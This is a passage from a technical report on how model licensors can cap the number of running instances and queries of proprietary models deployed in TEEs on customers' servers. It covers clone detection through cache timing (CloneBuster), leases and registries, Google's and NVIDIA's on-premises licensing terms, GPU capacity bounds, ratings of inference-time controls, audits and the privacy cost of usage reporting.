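| T-Lease (Trach and colleagues) | Using the timer | Up to 5% overhead in most cases |
| Live migration (Gu and colleagues) | Moving a virtual machine with 64 enclaves | 4.7% more time, 3 ms more downtime |

Attestation accounts for about 260 of the 270 milliseconds that ReplicaTEE needs to admit an enclave. Soriente and colleagues left out the time needed to contact Intel's attestation service, so a real deployment would be slower. The T-Lease figures come from machines that Trach and colleagues configured to have few interruptions, and a busy server would renew its leases more often.

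Later systems offer more robust storage for a registry's records. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, combines a small program in a TEE with ordinary fault-tolerant storage to create a ledger that accepts only additions, which applications can use to detect outdated data. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes a system that runs the ledger and the programs that use it inside TEEs. Microsoft uses this system in production for services such as Azure Confidential Ledger. A licensor would still have to write the rules for counting instances and ending leases.

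Some of these methods carry over better than others to confidential virtual machines, the usual choice for running a large model on GPUs inside a TEE. ReplicaTEE's admission check should work there, since it needs only attestation and a session key. The check is harder to avoid on TDX because TDX has no sealing. Niu and colleagues expect Narrator to extend easily to AMD's SEV, but they built and tested it on SGX. Narrator would need another way to identify a machine on TDX, because it derives the machine's identifier from the sealing key.

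The clock is the harder part to transfer, because T-Lease detects pauses through a memory area specific to SGX enclaves and would need a different mechanism in a confidential virtual machine. Wilde and colleagues note that support for trusted time varies between TEEs, and their Keyfort extension for RISC-V puts both trusted time and the limit on clones in the firmware. A licensor that relies on leases has to check which clock its loader reads, and whether the operator can slow that clock or delay its readings.

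## Detecting extra copies on one machine

A registry works only if someone other than the operator controls it, and its leases need regular contact. CloneBuster needs neither, because each enclave checks for itself whether another enclave with the same code is running on the same machine. This could suit an operator with an isolated server. Briongos and Soriente present CloneBuster in the same paper as their first survey of SGX applications.

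### How the cache reveals a clone

The check uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. All the processor's cores share the largest level of the cache, so enclaves and ordinary programs compete for space in it. This level is divided into sets, each with a fixed number of 64-byte places called ways. When a set is full, new data pushes out old data. A program can detect that its data has been pushed out by timing a read, because fetching the data from main memory takes noticeably longer.

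Security researchers usually treat this as a weakness, since one program can learn about another from the delays. CloneBuster uses the same effect as a signal between clones:

1. The enclave uses a group of 16 cache sets that is the same for every enclave with its code. There are 64 such groups, so enclaves with different code can use different ones.
2. It finds memory addresses whose data will fill those sets. If its tests show that it cannot cover the whole group, it should refuse to run.
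3. It fills some of the ways in each set with its own data.
4. It reads this data over and over and times each read. A fast read means that the data is still in the cache, and a slow one means that something has pushed it out.
5. A detection program examines a series of these results, called an observation window, and decides whether a clone is present.

An enclave controls only part of where its data goes in the cache, and the operating system controls the rest. The enclave can narrow the location to 16 cache sets, so CloneBuster monitors all 16.

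CloneBuster times its reads with a second thread that counts upwards, much like the timer in S-FaaS. The main thread checks the count before and after each read. On SGX 2, enclaves can use the processor's cycle counter, so they could omit the second thread.

Two clones use the same cache sets and keep evicting each other's data. The evictions are detectable even if the clones take turns running, because the first clone's data is missing from the cache when it resumes.

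Briongos and Soriente let the developer decide how an enclave responds when it detects a copy, but expect that it would stop and notify its owner. The interference affects every copy, so under a one-instance licence the legitimate copy could stop along with the extra one. An honest operator whose software starts a second copy by mistake could lose both.

CloneBuster does not detect rollback, so a meter that stores its count on disk also needs a monotonic counter or another protection against rollback. Briongos and Soriente suggest that CloneBuster's check could also replace the administrator or the blockchain in setting up ROTE and Narrator.

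### Allowing more than one instance

A licence may permit several instances on one machine. CloneBuster can allow for this by changing how many ways each instance fills. Let *W* be the number of ways in a set, *m* the number that each instance fills and *N* the number of instances allowed. The permitted instances must fit together without pushing out each other's data:

*N* × *m* ≤ *W*

One more instance must be too many:

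(*N* + 1) × *m* > *W*

Together, these conditions give the rule

*W*/(*N* + 1) < *m* ≤ *W*/*N*

For a cache with 16 ways and a limit of two instances, *m*, the number of ways each instance fills, must be greater than 5.33 and at most 8. Briongos and Soriente choose 6. Two instances then fill 12 of the 16 ways. Three would need 18, so they push some data out of the cache, and all three can detect the loss.

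Since *m* has to be a whole number, the rule has no solution for some limits. On a 16-way cache, the results are:

| Instances allowed (*N*) | *m* must be greater than | *m* can be at most | Possible values of *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 8 | 6, 7 or 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.33 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 2.67 | None |
| 7 | 2 | 2.29 | None |
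| 8 | 1.78 | 2 | 2 |

The only limit above eight that works is 16. A licensor that sells seven instances on one machine would have to set the detector to five, denying the customer two of them, or to eight, allowing one too many. The possible limits also depend on the processor. A limit of five works with 16 ways but not with 12, where *m* would have to lie between 2 and 2.4.

Briongos and Soriente argue that an enclave could also use the rule to estimate how many copies are running. It would start with 12 ways and, if it detected interference, drop to 8, then 5, and so on until the interference stopped. On a 16-way cache, this method could not distinguish six copies from seven or eight, because all three give the same result at every value of *m*.

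### Error rates

Briongos and Soriente tested CloneBuster on one processor, a six-core Xeon E-2176G with a 12-megabyte, 16-way cache. They took 100,000 samples with a clone running and 100,000 without, first on an otherwise idle machine and then alongside various background programs. In the background tests, they ran enough copies of each program to bring the processor close to full load.

They compared several machine-learning classifiers with a simple detector that reports a clone when the number of slow reads passes a threshold. The simple detector was among the most accurate in most settings, and they preferred it because it needs little code. With 12 ways filled, its error rates were:

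| Reads per window | Idle: clones missed | Idle: false alarms | Video encoding: clones missed | Video encoding: false alarms | Image processing: clones missed | Image processing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 9.0% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| 256 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

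Longer windows help because any program that happens to use the same set may cause a single slow read, while a clone causes many. The delay is small, since a window of 256 reads takes about 115,000 processor cycles, or 31 microseconds on this chip.

Filling all 16 ways made the detector less accurate, because any other program that touched a monitored set then pushed out some of the enclave's data. With image processing in the background and the longest window, false alarms rose from 2% to 4%. Whether 9 or 12 ways worked better depended on the background program. Briongos and Soriente chose 12 because it generally missed fewer clones at a window of 256 reads, and they consider a missed clone worse than a false alarm.

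CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of clones detected. Half of the samples behind this score contained a clone, but an honest operator never runs an unauthorised copy, so only the false alarm rate matters for that operator.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem for a detector that runs all the time. At about 450 cycles per read, the test processor could complete about 8,000 windows of 1,024 reads every second. If the loader treated each window as a separate test, a false alarm rate of 0.2% would mean about 16 false alarms a second on an idle machine, so a loader that stopped at the first alarm would be useless.

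This problem is smaller in the applications Briongos and Soriente had in mind, where the detector has to run only during critical steps, such as between updating a counter and sealing data. They tested CloneBuster this way on BI-SGX, a service for computing on private data, using 10,000 runs with an attack and 10,000 without. With windows of at least 64 reads, it missed 0.04% of clones and raised false alarms in 0.15% of cases, even with video encoding in the background. A query cap has a similar critical step, when the meter updates its count, but an instance cap has none because an extra copy breaks the limit for as long as it runs.

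Detection was slightly less accurate when the limit was higher than one. Briongos and Soriente tested limits of two to five by running either the permitted number of instances or one more. With windows of 256 reads on an idle machine, F1 scores ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. With a background program running, the lowest score was 0.931, for a limit of two during image processing. They stopped at five because each enclave's timer needs its own physical core. With more enclaves than cores, the timer readings become irregular, and CloneBuster should treat that as suspicious.

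### What it costs to run

The paper's introduction gives a maximum performance penalty of 4%, but the averages it reports later are higher. For a set of cryptographic programs, throughput fell by 4.82% with 12 ways filled and 4.88% with 16. Slightly more than half of that drop came from the counting thread. For BI-SGX, the average penalties were 4.24% and 4.30%, with large variation between runs. Briongos and Soriente's slides from a 2023 security conference give a more accurate figure of less than 5%.

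CloneBuster also adds about 800 lines of code to the enclave, and the licensor has to trust that code along with the rest of the loader.

None of these tests involved a language model. A model that runs on the main processor reads far more data for each token than the cache can hold, so running it could push the data that CloneBuster monitors out of the cache. The tests used a processor from Intel's small Xeon E line, which has too little enclave memory for a large model, so the results cannot show how serious this problem would be.

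### When the operator owns the machine

Like Keyfort, CloneBuster covers only one machine, so the licensor also has to control which servers receive the model's key. With three approved servers and a limit of two instances on each, the operator can run at most six instances. But it cannot run a third instance on one server, even when another server is running fewer than two.

False alarms give anyone who controls the operating system a way to stop the service. Briongos and Soriente tested this by having the operating system fill parts of the monitored sets. Filling more than 768 of the 64-byte places always caused a false alarm, while filling fewer than 192 rarely did. Even with this interference, the detector missed less than 1% of clones. Under a licence, an operator who did this would only halt its own instances, but an honest operator may have to keep other demanding programs off the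 server to avoid false alarms.

The security analysis is less conclusive than the detection rates. Briongos and Soriente consider various ways a hostile operating system might interfere and argue that most would trigger an alarm, but they say it remains unclear whether CloneBuster can detect every such strategy. In the paper's conclusion, they make the stronger claim that a malicious operating system cannot avoid detection. A licensor should rely on the more cautious statement.

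A more basic difficulty for licensing is that CloneBuster, as Briongos and Soriente write, is "not designed to counter a malicious cloud provider". It is meant to stop an intruder who has taken over the operating system on an honest provider's machine. The enclave needs correct information about the processor's cache, which the developer builds into the program or the enclave's owner supplies after attestation. Briongos and Soriente trust the provider to describe its processors truthfully, because being caught lying would damage its reputation.

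Under a model licence, the operator takes the provider's place. The operator may be the licensor's only source of information about the server, and it saves money if an extra copy goes unnoticed. CloneBuster would still help detect accidental copies, or copies made by an employee or intruder who controls the operating system but cannot choose the hardware. Against a dishonest operator, a licensor would need an independent way to confirm which processor is in the server.

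It is also unclear whether the detection method would work on newer hardware. The test processor has an inclusive cache, in which the shared level also contains everything in each core's private cache. Briongos and Soriente expected the next Xeon processors with SGX to use a different design. They cite a published technique that might work there but did not test it.

CloneBuster's developers also think confidential virtual machines on AMD's SEV could detect each other through the cache. The host can clone one of these virtual machines on the same computer and, unless the owner has forbidden migration, on other computers too. The developers did not build a version for SEV, so CloneBuster is untested on the systems where a licensor would most likely want it.

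### Reserving the machine's counters

*Proof of Luck* (Milutinovic, Wu and colleagues, 2016) prevents clones with monotonic counters instead of the cache. In its blockchain, each participant's enclave draws a random number, and the highest number decides whose block comes next. Without the counters, a participant could run ten copies on one processor and get ten draws.

To detect other copies, an enclave tries to create as many monotonic counters as SGX allows, which was 256 at the time. If another copy already holds them, the attempt fails. The enclave also increments a counter when it starts, then checks that the value has not changed before it releases its result. Suppose copy A raises the counter to 8 and copy B then raises it to 9. When A finishes its draw, it finds 9 instead of 8 and releases nothing.

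Applied to a licence, this method would give a definite answer, unlike a detector that interprets delays and sometimes makes errors. But it allows only one copy per machine, so it could not enforce a limit of four instances on a single server. One version of Milutinovic and colleagues' system also uses the linkable attestation signatures described earlier to ensure that results come from different processors.

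In the survey described earlier, Briongos and colleagues say that *Proof of Luck* leaves no counters for other applications on the machine. But Milutinovic and colleagues say SGX allows up to 256 counters for each enclave identity. In a reply on Intel's support forum, Selvaraj cites the company's developer guide for a limit of 256 per enclave. If that is correct, applications with other identities keep their own counters, and the method affects them much less than the survey suggests.

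The method has a more serious problem on servers because enclaves there lack the system enclave that provides monotonic counters, according to a 2021 Intel support article. Intel had also removed this service from all Linux systems, including desktops. Another Intel support article from that year, *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, notes that some cloud providers use a separate security chip for counters. Under its instructions for using outside sources, the enclave sends its requests through ordinary software, which the operator controls.

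## Judging a limit on a deployed model

Google and NVIDIA both publish documents on running proprietary models in TEEs on a customer's own servers. The limits in those documents apply to servers, GPUs, users or consumption. Neither company claims in these documents that it uses attestation to cap the number of running copies.

### Gemini on a customer's premises

Google offers its Gemini models through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud platform that runs at the customer's site. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the August 2025 release included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and supported confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs. Google Distributed Cloud comes in a version that stays connected to Google and an air-gapped version that has no outside network connection. Cirrascale, a reseller, advertises both.

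According to the product documentation page *how it works*, a deployment of the connected version is one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The customer buys the server, but the software runs only on the exact configuration Google has certified. The customer gives Google the server's service tags and other hardware identifiers, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Gemini then runs in confidential virtual machines, which Google says protect the model's weights and the customer's prompts during use.

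The server must also maintain a heartbeat with Google for remote attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. This works much like a 30-minute lease. If the connection fails at noon and returns at 12:45, users lose the model for at least 15 minutes.

Google's description of the heartbeat does not mention counting instances. This report has so far assumed an operator who runs the operating system, but Google's customer may have less opportunity to start extra instances. According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google deploys and manages the software, while the customer maintains the hardware.

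The air-gapped version cannot send a heartbeat to Google, so the contract matters more. Google requires customers to stay within a "Scope of Use", which covers any limits it sets on installation or usage in the order form or elsewhere. Customers may make only the copies they need to use the software, plus a reasonable number of backups. An order form could limit the number of instances, but the published terms don't specify a maximum.

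The same terms give the customer much of the responsibility for protecting the model. Only a small group of staff or agents may have access to copy, download or back up the model's files. The customer must also keep the machines in secured rooms, log access and track who has custody of the hardware and storage media.

### NVIDIA's licences and its design for proprietary models

NVIDIA's enterprise software licence of May 2026 allows licensing by processor socket, GPU, server or concurrent user, among other units, and by metered use such as hours. On a customer's premises, a per-GPU licence counts the physical GPUs that the software accesses, and a per-node licence counts physical servers. In a cloud, a per-node licence counts the virtual machines running the software. This virtual machine count is the closest of these measures to an instance limit, but two copies in one virtual machine would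 count as one.

The licence covers software such as NVIDIA AI Enterprise, but its definition of a model excludes language models and other generative models, which have separate terms. A customer may therefore need one licence for the software that serves a language model and another for the model itself.

NVIDIA enforces some of its licences with a licence server. NVIDIA's *License Server Overview* describes one version that NVIDIA hosts and another that runs on the customer's premises, including air-gapped sites. According to NVIDIA, a networked program leases a floating licence from a shared pool and returns it when finished. The system guards against customers who turn back the clock to prolong a licence. NVIDIA's known issues for its virtual GPU software include a case where a program can fail to get a licence because its clock and the server's disagree after a daylight-saving change,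 which NVIDIA classes as intended behaviour.

NVIDIA also publishes a reference design for suppliers that want to run proprietary models on customers' machines, and promotes it partly as a way for customers to rely less on metered online services and make costs more predictable. As is usual, the weights are encrypted and the key is released after attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* calls attestation "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable". The conditions it lists for key release cover the software, hardware and security settings, but don't limit how many virtual machines may receive the key.

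NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists nine tests for such a system. In one, an altered virtual machine requests the key, and in another, a GPU is not in confidential mode. None of them tests what happens when an operator exceeds an instance cap by starting a second, fully approved virtual machine that requests the key. A licensor that wants such a cap has to add its own admission rule, such as ReplicaTEE's count of current leases.

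| Product or design | Published limit | Protection of the weights | Claim to cap instances by attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected | One certified server per deployment | Confidential virtual machines | None |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Whatever the order's Scope of Use sets | Customer's security duties, on a platform that supports confidential computing | None |
| NVIDIA enterprise software | Sockets, GPUs, servers, users or consumption | Outside the scope of the licence for generative models | None |
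| NVIDIA design for proprietary models | Approved software, hardware and settings | Confidential virtual machines and GPUs | None |

### Binding a licence to a device

A limit on machines is the simplest of these limits to check, because the licensor can send the model's key only to approved servers. The operator can then run the model without reporting each use, so device-bound licences suit isolated sites.

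How well this works depends on the identifier. A service tag helps with orders and audits, but the customer reports it. Google's description of the connected service does not mention checking the tag when the model starts. An identifier in a signed attestation report is stronger evidence, because an operator would have to defeat the hardware's protection to forge it.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes using TEEs to stop customers from moving licensed weights between devices. This use has clear precedents, though Vinjam and Narukulla describe it as new to their knowledge. SGX sealing already ties stored data to one processor, and MLCapsule used it in 2018 to store a licensed model's weights on a customer's machine.

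The licensor also has to decide what counts as the device. If the licence is tied only to the main processor's identity, the operator could replace the GPUs with faster ones and get more work from the same licence. Binding the licence to each GPU prevents this, but the licensor then has to approve a replacement whenever a GPU fails. A limit of one "server" is also vague because products differ so much in size. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, for example, advertises protection for its Vera Rubin NVL72, which fills a rack.

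A device-bound licence does not limit the number of copies on the approved device. Some methods described earlier, such as Keyfort's launch check and CloneBuster's cache test, are meant to do so, but Google and NVIDIA mention nothing similar.

### What a known set of GPUs can produce

Even if the licensor cannot count the copies on a server, they all share its GPUs. The hardware therefore limits how many answers the operator can get:

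*A* ≤ *G* × *r* × *t* / *ℓ*

Here *A* is the number of answers, *G* is the number of GPUs, *r* is the highest rate at which one GPU can generate tokens, *t* is the time in seconds, and *ℓ* is the average answer length in tokens. The number of copies does not appear in the formula.

Vinjam and Narukulla give representative speeds for a 70-billion-parameter model, including 680 tokens per second for a server with eight H100 GPUs, or 85 per GPU. Assume that this is the highest possible rate, that the average answer has 500 tokens, and that reading the questions takes no time. In one day, the server can then produce at most

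8 × 85 × 86,400 / 500 ≈ 117,500 answers

The result is the same for one copy on eight GPUs and for two copies on four GPUs each. If the operator starts eight clones, each with an allowance of 100,000 queries, their combined allowance is 800,000, but the server would take almost seven days to answer that many.

The first assumption is the weakest. A rate of 85 tokens per second is about what one H100 can reach when it generates a single answer at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read all the weights from its memory. Vinjam and Narukulla put the weights at 38 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, and the H100's memory speed at 3.35 terabytes per second:

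3,350 / 38 ≈ 88 tokens per second

A busy server generates many answers at once, so each time it reads the weights it produces a token for every one of them. If this made the server 20 times faster, the limit would be about 2.35 million answers a day. A licensor therefore has to measure the highest rate its own model and software can reach on that hardware, and repeat the test after an update, because faster software raises the limit.

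The capacity limit is too loose to enforce most query caps. Under the original assumptions, the server could produce about 3.5 million answers in 30 days, which is 35 times the cap if the licence allows 100,000 a month. The limit is more useful when the licensor sells a server's full capacity, as with a licence priced per GPU. An extra copy then costs the licensor little, because the price already covers the hardware it runs on.

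GPU memory also limits the number of copies. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 640 gigabytes in total, enough for the weights of 16 copies at 38 gigabytes each. The practical number is lower because each copy also needs memory for the conversations it is processing.

A model that needs all eight GPUs leaves no room for a second copy. This could enforce a limit of one instance if the loader refuses to run on fewer GPUs and the hardware does not share them between virtual machines. NVIDIA's tests check that the key service refuses a virtual machine with the wrong number of virtual processors, but NVIDIA presents this as protection against tampering and does not suggest using it to limit instances.

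All these limits hold only if the model cannot run on anything but the known GPUs. If the operator has another approved server, its capacity counts too. If the operator extracts the weights, it can run them on any suitable hardware, and the calculation no longer applies.

### Ansari's ratings of inference-time controls

Hosted services already have many of the controls that a licensor wants on a customer's server. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 ways to govern AI models in use, for purposes such as regulation and international agreements. Six monitor use, seven verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules.

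Ansari rated 15 of the 20 as currently deployable, which means that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. The rating does not mean that the control is complete or hard to evade. Ansari assessed resistance separately, for developers, deployers, users and people who modify a model, each at three levels of capability. This gives 12 possible adversaries. The results for the four mechanisms closest to a licence limit are:

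| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting queries and tokens | Deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Licensing and access control | Deployable | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Rate limits | Deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Attestation of a model in a TEE | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a deployer with a state's capabilities. A deployer is whoever runs the model for others, which under a customer-run licence is the operator. Most operators are far less capable than a state, but a licensor cannot assume they will all cooperate. Ansari finds that the high readiness ratings hold only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability.

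The evidence for licensing comes largely from providers' hosted services. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail, and from Amazon's Bedrock more briefly. In these services, "licensing" means giving accounts different levels of access, which the provider enforces on machines that it or its cloud partner controls. The ratings are good evidence that providers can meter such accounts, but little evidence about a model on a customer's server, and Ansari treats local deployment as outside the rated setting.

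Attestation got a lower readiness rating because none of the four providers offered it through the service customers use to query models. Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions and considers the technology ready. Google's on-premises Gemini service supports that view, since it already combines a proprietary model with attestation.

To check the readiness ratings, a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five. On the other two, which Ansari had rated deployable, the second rater was one step stricter. If Ansari had adopted the stricter ratings, 13 mechanisms would have counted as deployable instead of 15.

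Ansari also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. It was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Ansari warns against reading too much into a figure based on seven mechanisms. The check covered only readiness, so it does not support the finding about state deployers.

### One licence in three settings

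Suppose a licence allows four instances and a fixed number of queries. What the licensor can enforce depends on where the model runs and whether the server stays in contact:

| Question | Offline server | Server that renews leases | Service hosted by the licensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system count? | Approved machines, and each enclave's own queries | Instances holding a lease, and queries if they share one total | Queries, tokens and instances |
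| Who keeps the count? | The meter on the operator's machine | A registry outside the operator's control | The licensor |
| What happens after a restart? | The model can resume if the key is available on site | The new instance has to apply for a place | The licensor's totals continue |
| What happens after a disconnection? | Nothing changes | Each instance stops when its lease ends | The customer gets no answers |
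| What could reveal a breach? | Inspections, local logs and custody records | Requests beyond the cap, missed renewals and inspections | Account, payment and usage records |

On the offline server, the licensor can reliably limit which device runs the model. The licensor can limit queries only if the meter's stored count cannot be rolled back and clones cannot each start with their own allowance. It cannot directly confirm that only four instances are running.

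A key service on the customer's premises would help because every new virtual machine would have to request the key from it. NVIDIA's design allows this arrangement. The service's key-release log would show a fifth request, but the log alone could not distinguish an extra copy from a replacement after a crash. The licensor also has to trust whoever runs the service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator and physical attacks among the threats the design does not stop. If the operator's staff administer the service, they could change its rules or log.

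The offline server also receives corrections slowly. Google requires air-gapped customers to install each new software release within 30 days of notice. If a meter has a fault that lets the operator exceed the limit, a customer following the contract could keep the faulty version for most of a month.

With leases, the licensor can refuse a fifth instance before it receives the key. Gemini's connected service is the nearest commercial example, although Google does not describe its heartbeat as a way to count copies. A licensor judging such a service would need to know whether each instance has its own heartbeat or the whole server shares one, because with a shared heartbeat a fifth instance could run for as long as the server stays connected. The licensor would also need to know which clock measures the 30 minutes and whether the operator can slow it.

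Controlling the key without a lease gives less protection. In NVIDIA's tests, when the supplier disables a model's key, the model fails to decrypt the next time it starts. The tests do not cover a copy that is already running, which has its weights in memory and no longer needs the key. A licensor that discovered a fifth instance could stop it from restarting, but the instance might keep running for weeks before then. With a 30-minute lease, it would have to stop within half an hour.

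A registry also produces evidence that an offline server does not. One request for a fifth place may be an innocent mistake, and one missed renewal may be a network fault, but a pattern is more informative. If an operator repeatedly reports a crash and then asks for a replacement, the licensor can inspect the server or ask for its logs.

In the hosted service, the licensor runs every instance and decides how many to run, so an instance cap is usually unnecessary. The licensor instead limits each customer's queries or tokens, and its records keep the customer's total even if an instance crashes. Providers also return a usage record with each answer, as Ansari notes, so customers can check the bill against their own total.

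Customers can still multiply their allowance by opening more accounts. Ansari lists queries spread over many false identities as a threat from users. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests a minute in May 2026, so ten accounts would allow 500. The provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same customer, much as the licensor of a local model has to work out which enclaves are extra copies. But the provider has far more evidence, because every request passes through its systems.

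### Audits and remedies

Where the technical count is incomplete, the contract can require the customer to report its use and allow the licensor to check. Google's February 2024 terms for Google Distributed Cloud Hosted require the customer to report in writing on its use of each software product and to help verify the report if Google asks, and they reserve Google's right to audit. The current air-gapped terms apply the main agreement's rules on verifying reports to the customer's security duties.

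NVIDIA's enterprise licence lets NVIDIA or an independent auditor check a customer's records once a year, or more often after an earlier breach. The customer must keep those records for three years after the agreement ends. If the audit finds an underpayment, the customer pays the difference plus interest of up to 1.5% a month. If the shortfall exceeds 5% of what the customer owed, or the breach is material, the customer also pays reasonable audit costs.

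Suppose a customer owed $100,000 but paid $90,000, and the missing $10,000 is a year overdue. With simple interest at the maximum rate, the customer owes another $1,800, for a total of $11,800. Because the shortfall is 10%, the customer also pays for the audit.

Repayment and interest alone are a weak deterrent. A customer that considered nothing else would save money on average by underpaying, unless it expected to be caught with a probability above

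10,000 / 11,800 ≈ 85%

The other remedies are much stronger. NVIDIA can end the agreement if a customer does not correct a material breach, usually within 30 days. Liability is generally limited to the amount paid over the previous 12 months, but that limit does not apply to breaches of the licence grant or its restrictions, which prohibit customers from bypassing technical limits. After termination, NVIDIA can require written confirmation that the customer has destroyed all its copies.

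NVIDIA also uses its contract to address the problem, described earlier, of an operator running the old and new versions of a program together. An update does not add licences, so the customer has to stop using old versions where necessary to stay within the licensed number.

Google may immediately suspend or end a customer's use of its models if the customer breaches the security duties in Google's air-gapped terms. However, Google cannot send a stop command to a server with no connection. Unless the software has its own expiry date, suspension depends on the customer's cooperation or a court order.

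An operator that hides a fifth instance can also leave it out of the usage records, so an audit that relies on those records alone could miss it. Auditors can compare the records with other evidence, such as the key-release log, GPU purchase records and the custody records that Google requires. They can also use the capacity calculation to compare reported usage with what the operator's servers could produce. An operator that reports 50,000 answers a month but has bought servers able to produce millions may have a good explanation, such as spare capacity for busy periods, but auditors have reason to ask for one.

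Inspecting the server may reveal copies running that day, but it cannot show how many ran the month before, because an extra instance can disappear as soon as the operator stops it. To check past use, auditors need logs that the operator could not alter.

### The privacy cost of reporting

Many customers choose a local model because they do not want its owner to see how they use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of the customer's data and the secrecy of the model as separate goals, and a system may achieve only one. A meter that protects the licensor can therefore reveal the customer's usage unless its design limits what it reports.

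In NVIDIA's reference design, the model provider sees neither the questions nor the answers. The customer decides what the system may log, and NVIDIA lists operational logs among the things the provider should not be able to access. A provider that wants usage reports must agree on an exception with the customer. A count of queries or tokens is enough for billing and contains no text from the questions or answers.

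Even usage totals can reveal something about a licensee's activity. Hourly figures from a law firm or a government department could show when it was working on something urgent, and lease renewals show when each server was running. A monthly total reveals less, but the licensor may not learn of a breach until weeks later.

Under NVIDIA's confidential-computing terms of September 2026, its attestation services may collect a customer's internet address and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. NVIDIA may use this information to provide the service, maintain security and troubleshoot problems, and says it deletes the data when it no longer needs it for those purposes.

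Customers can reduce this contact by running NVIDIA's Trust Outpost, which stores local copies of approved software measurements and certificate status. But if NVIDIA revokes a certificate after the local copy was last updated, a verifier that relies on that copy may still accept the certificate.

Hosted services collect the most data because the provider's systems handle every question and answer. Ansari reports that OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default in May 2026, while Google's standard period was 90 days. OpenAI offered some customers an option with no data retention. The provider can still count these customers' tokens for billing, but it has less evidence if it later suspects that several accounts belong to one customer.
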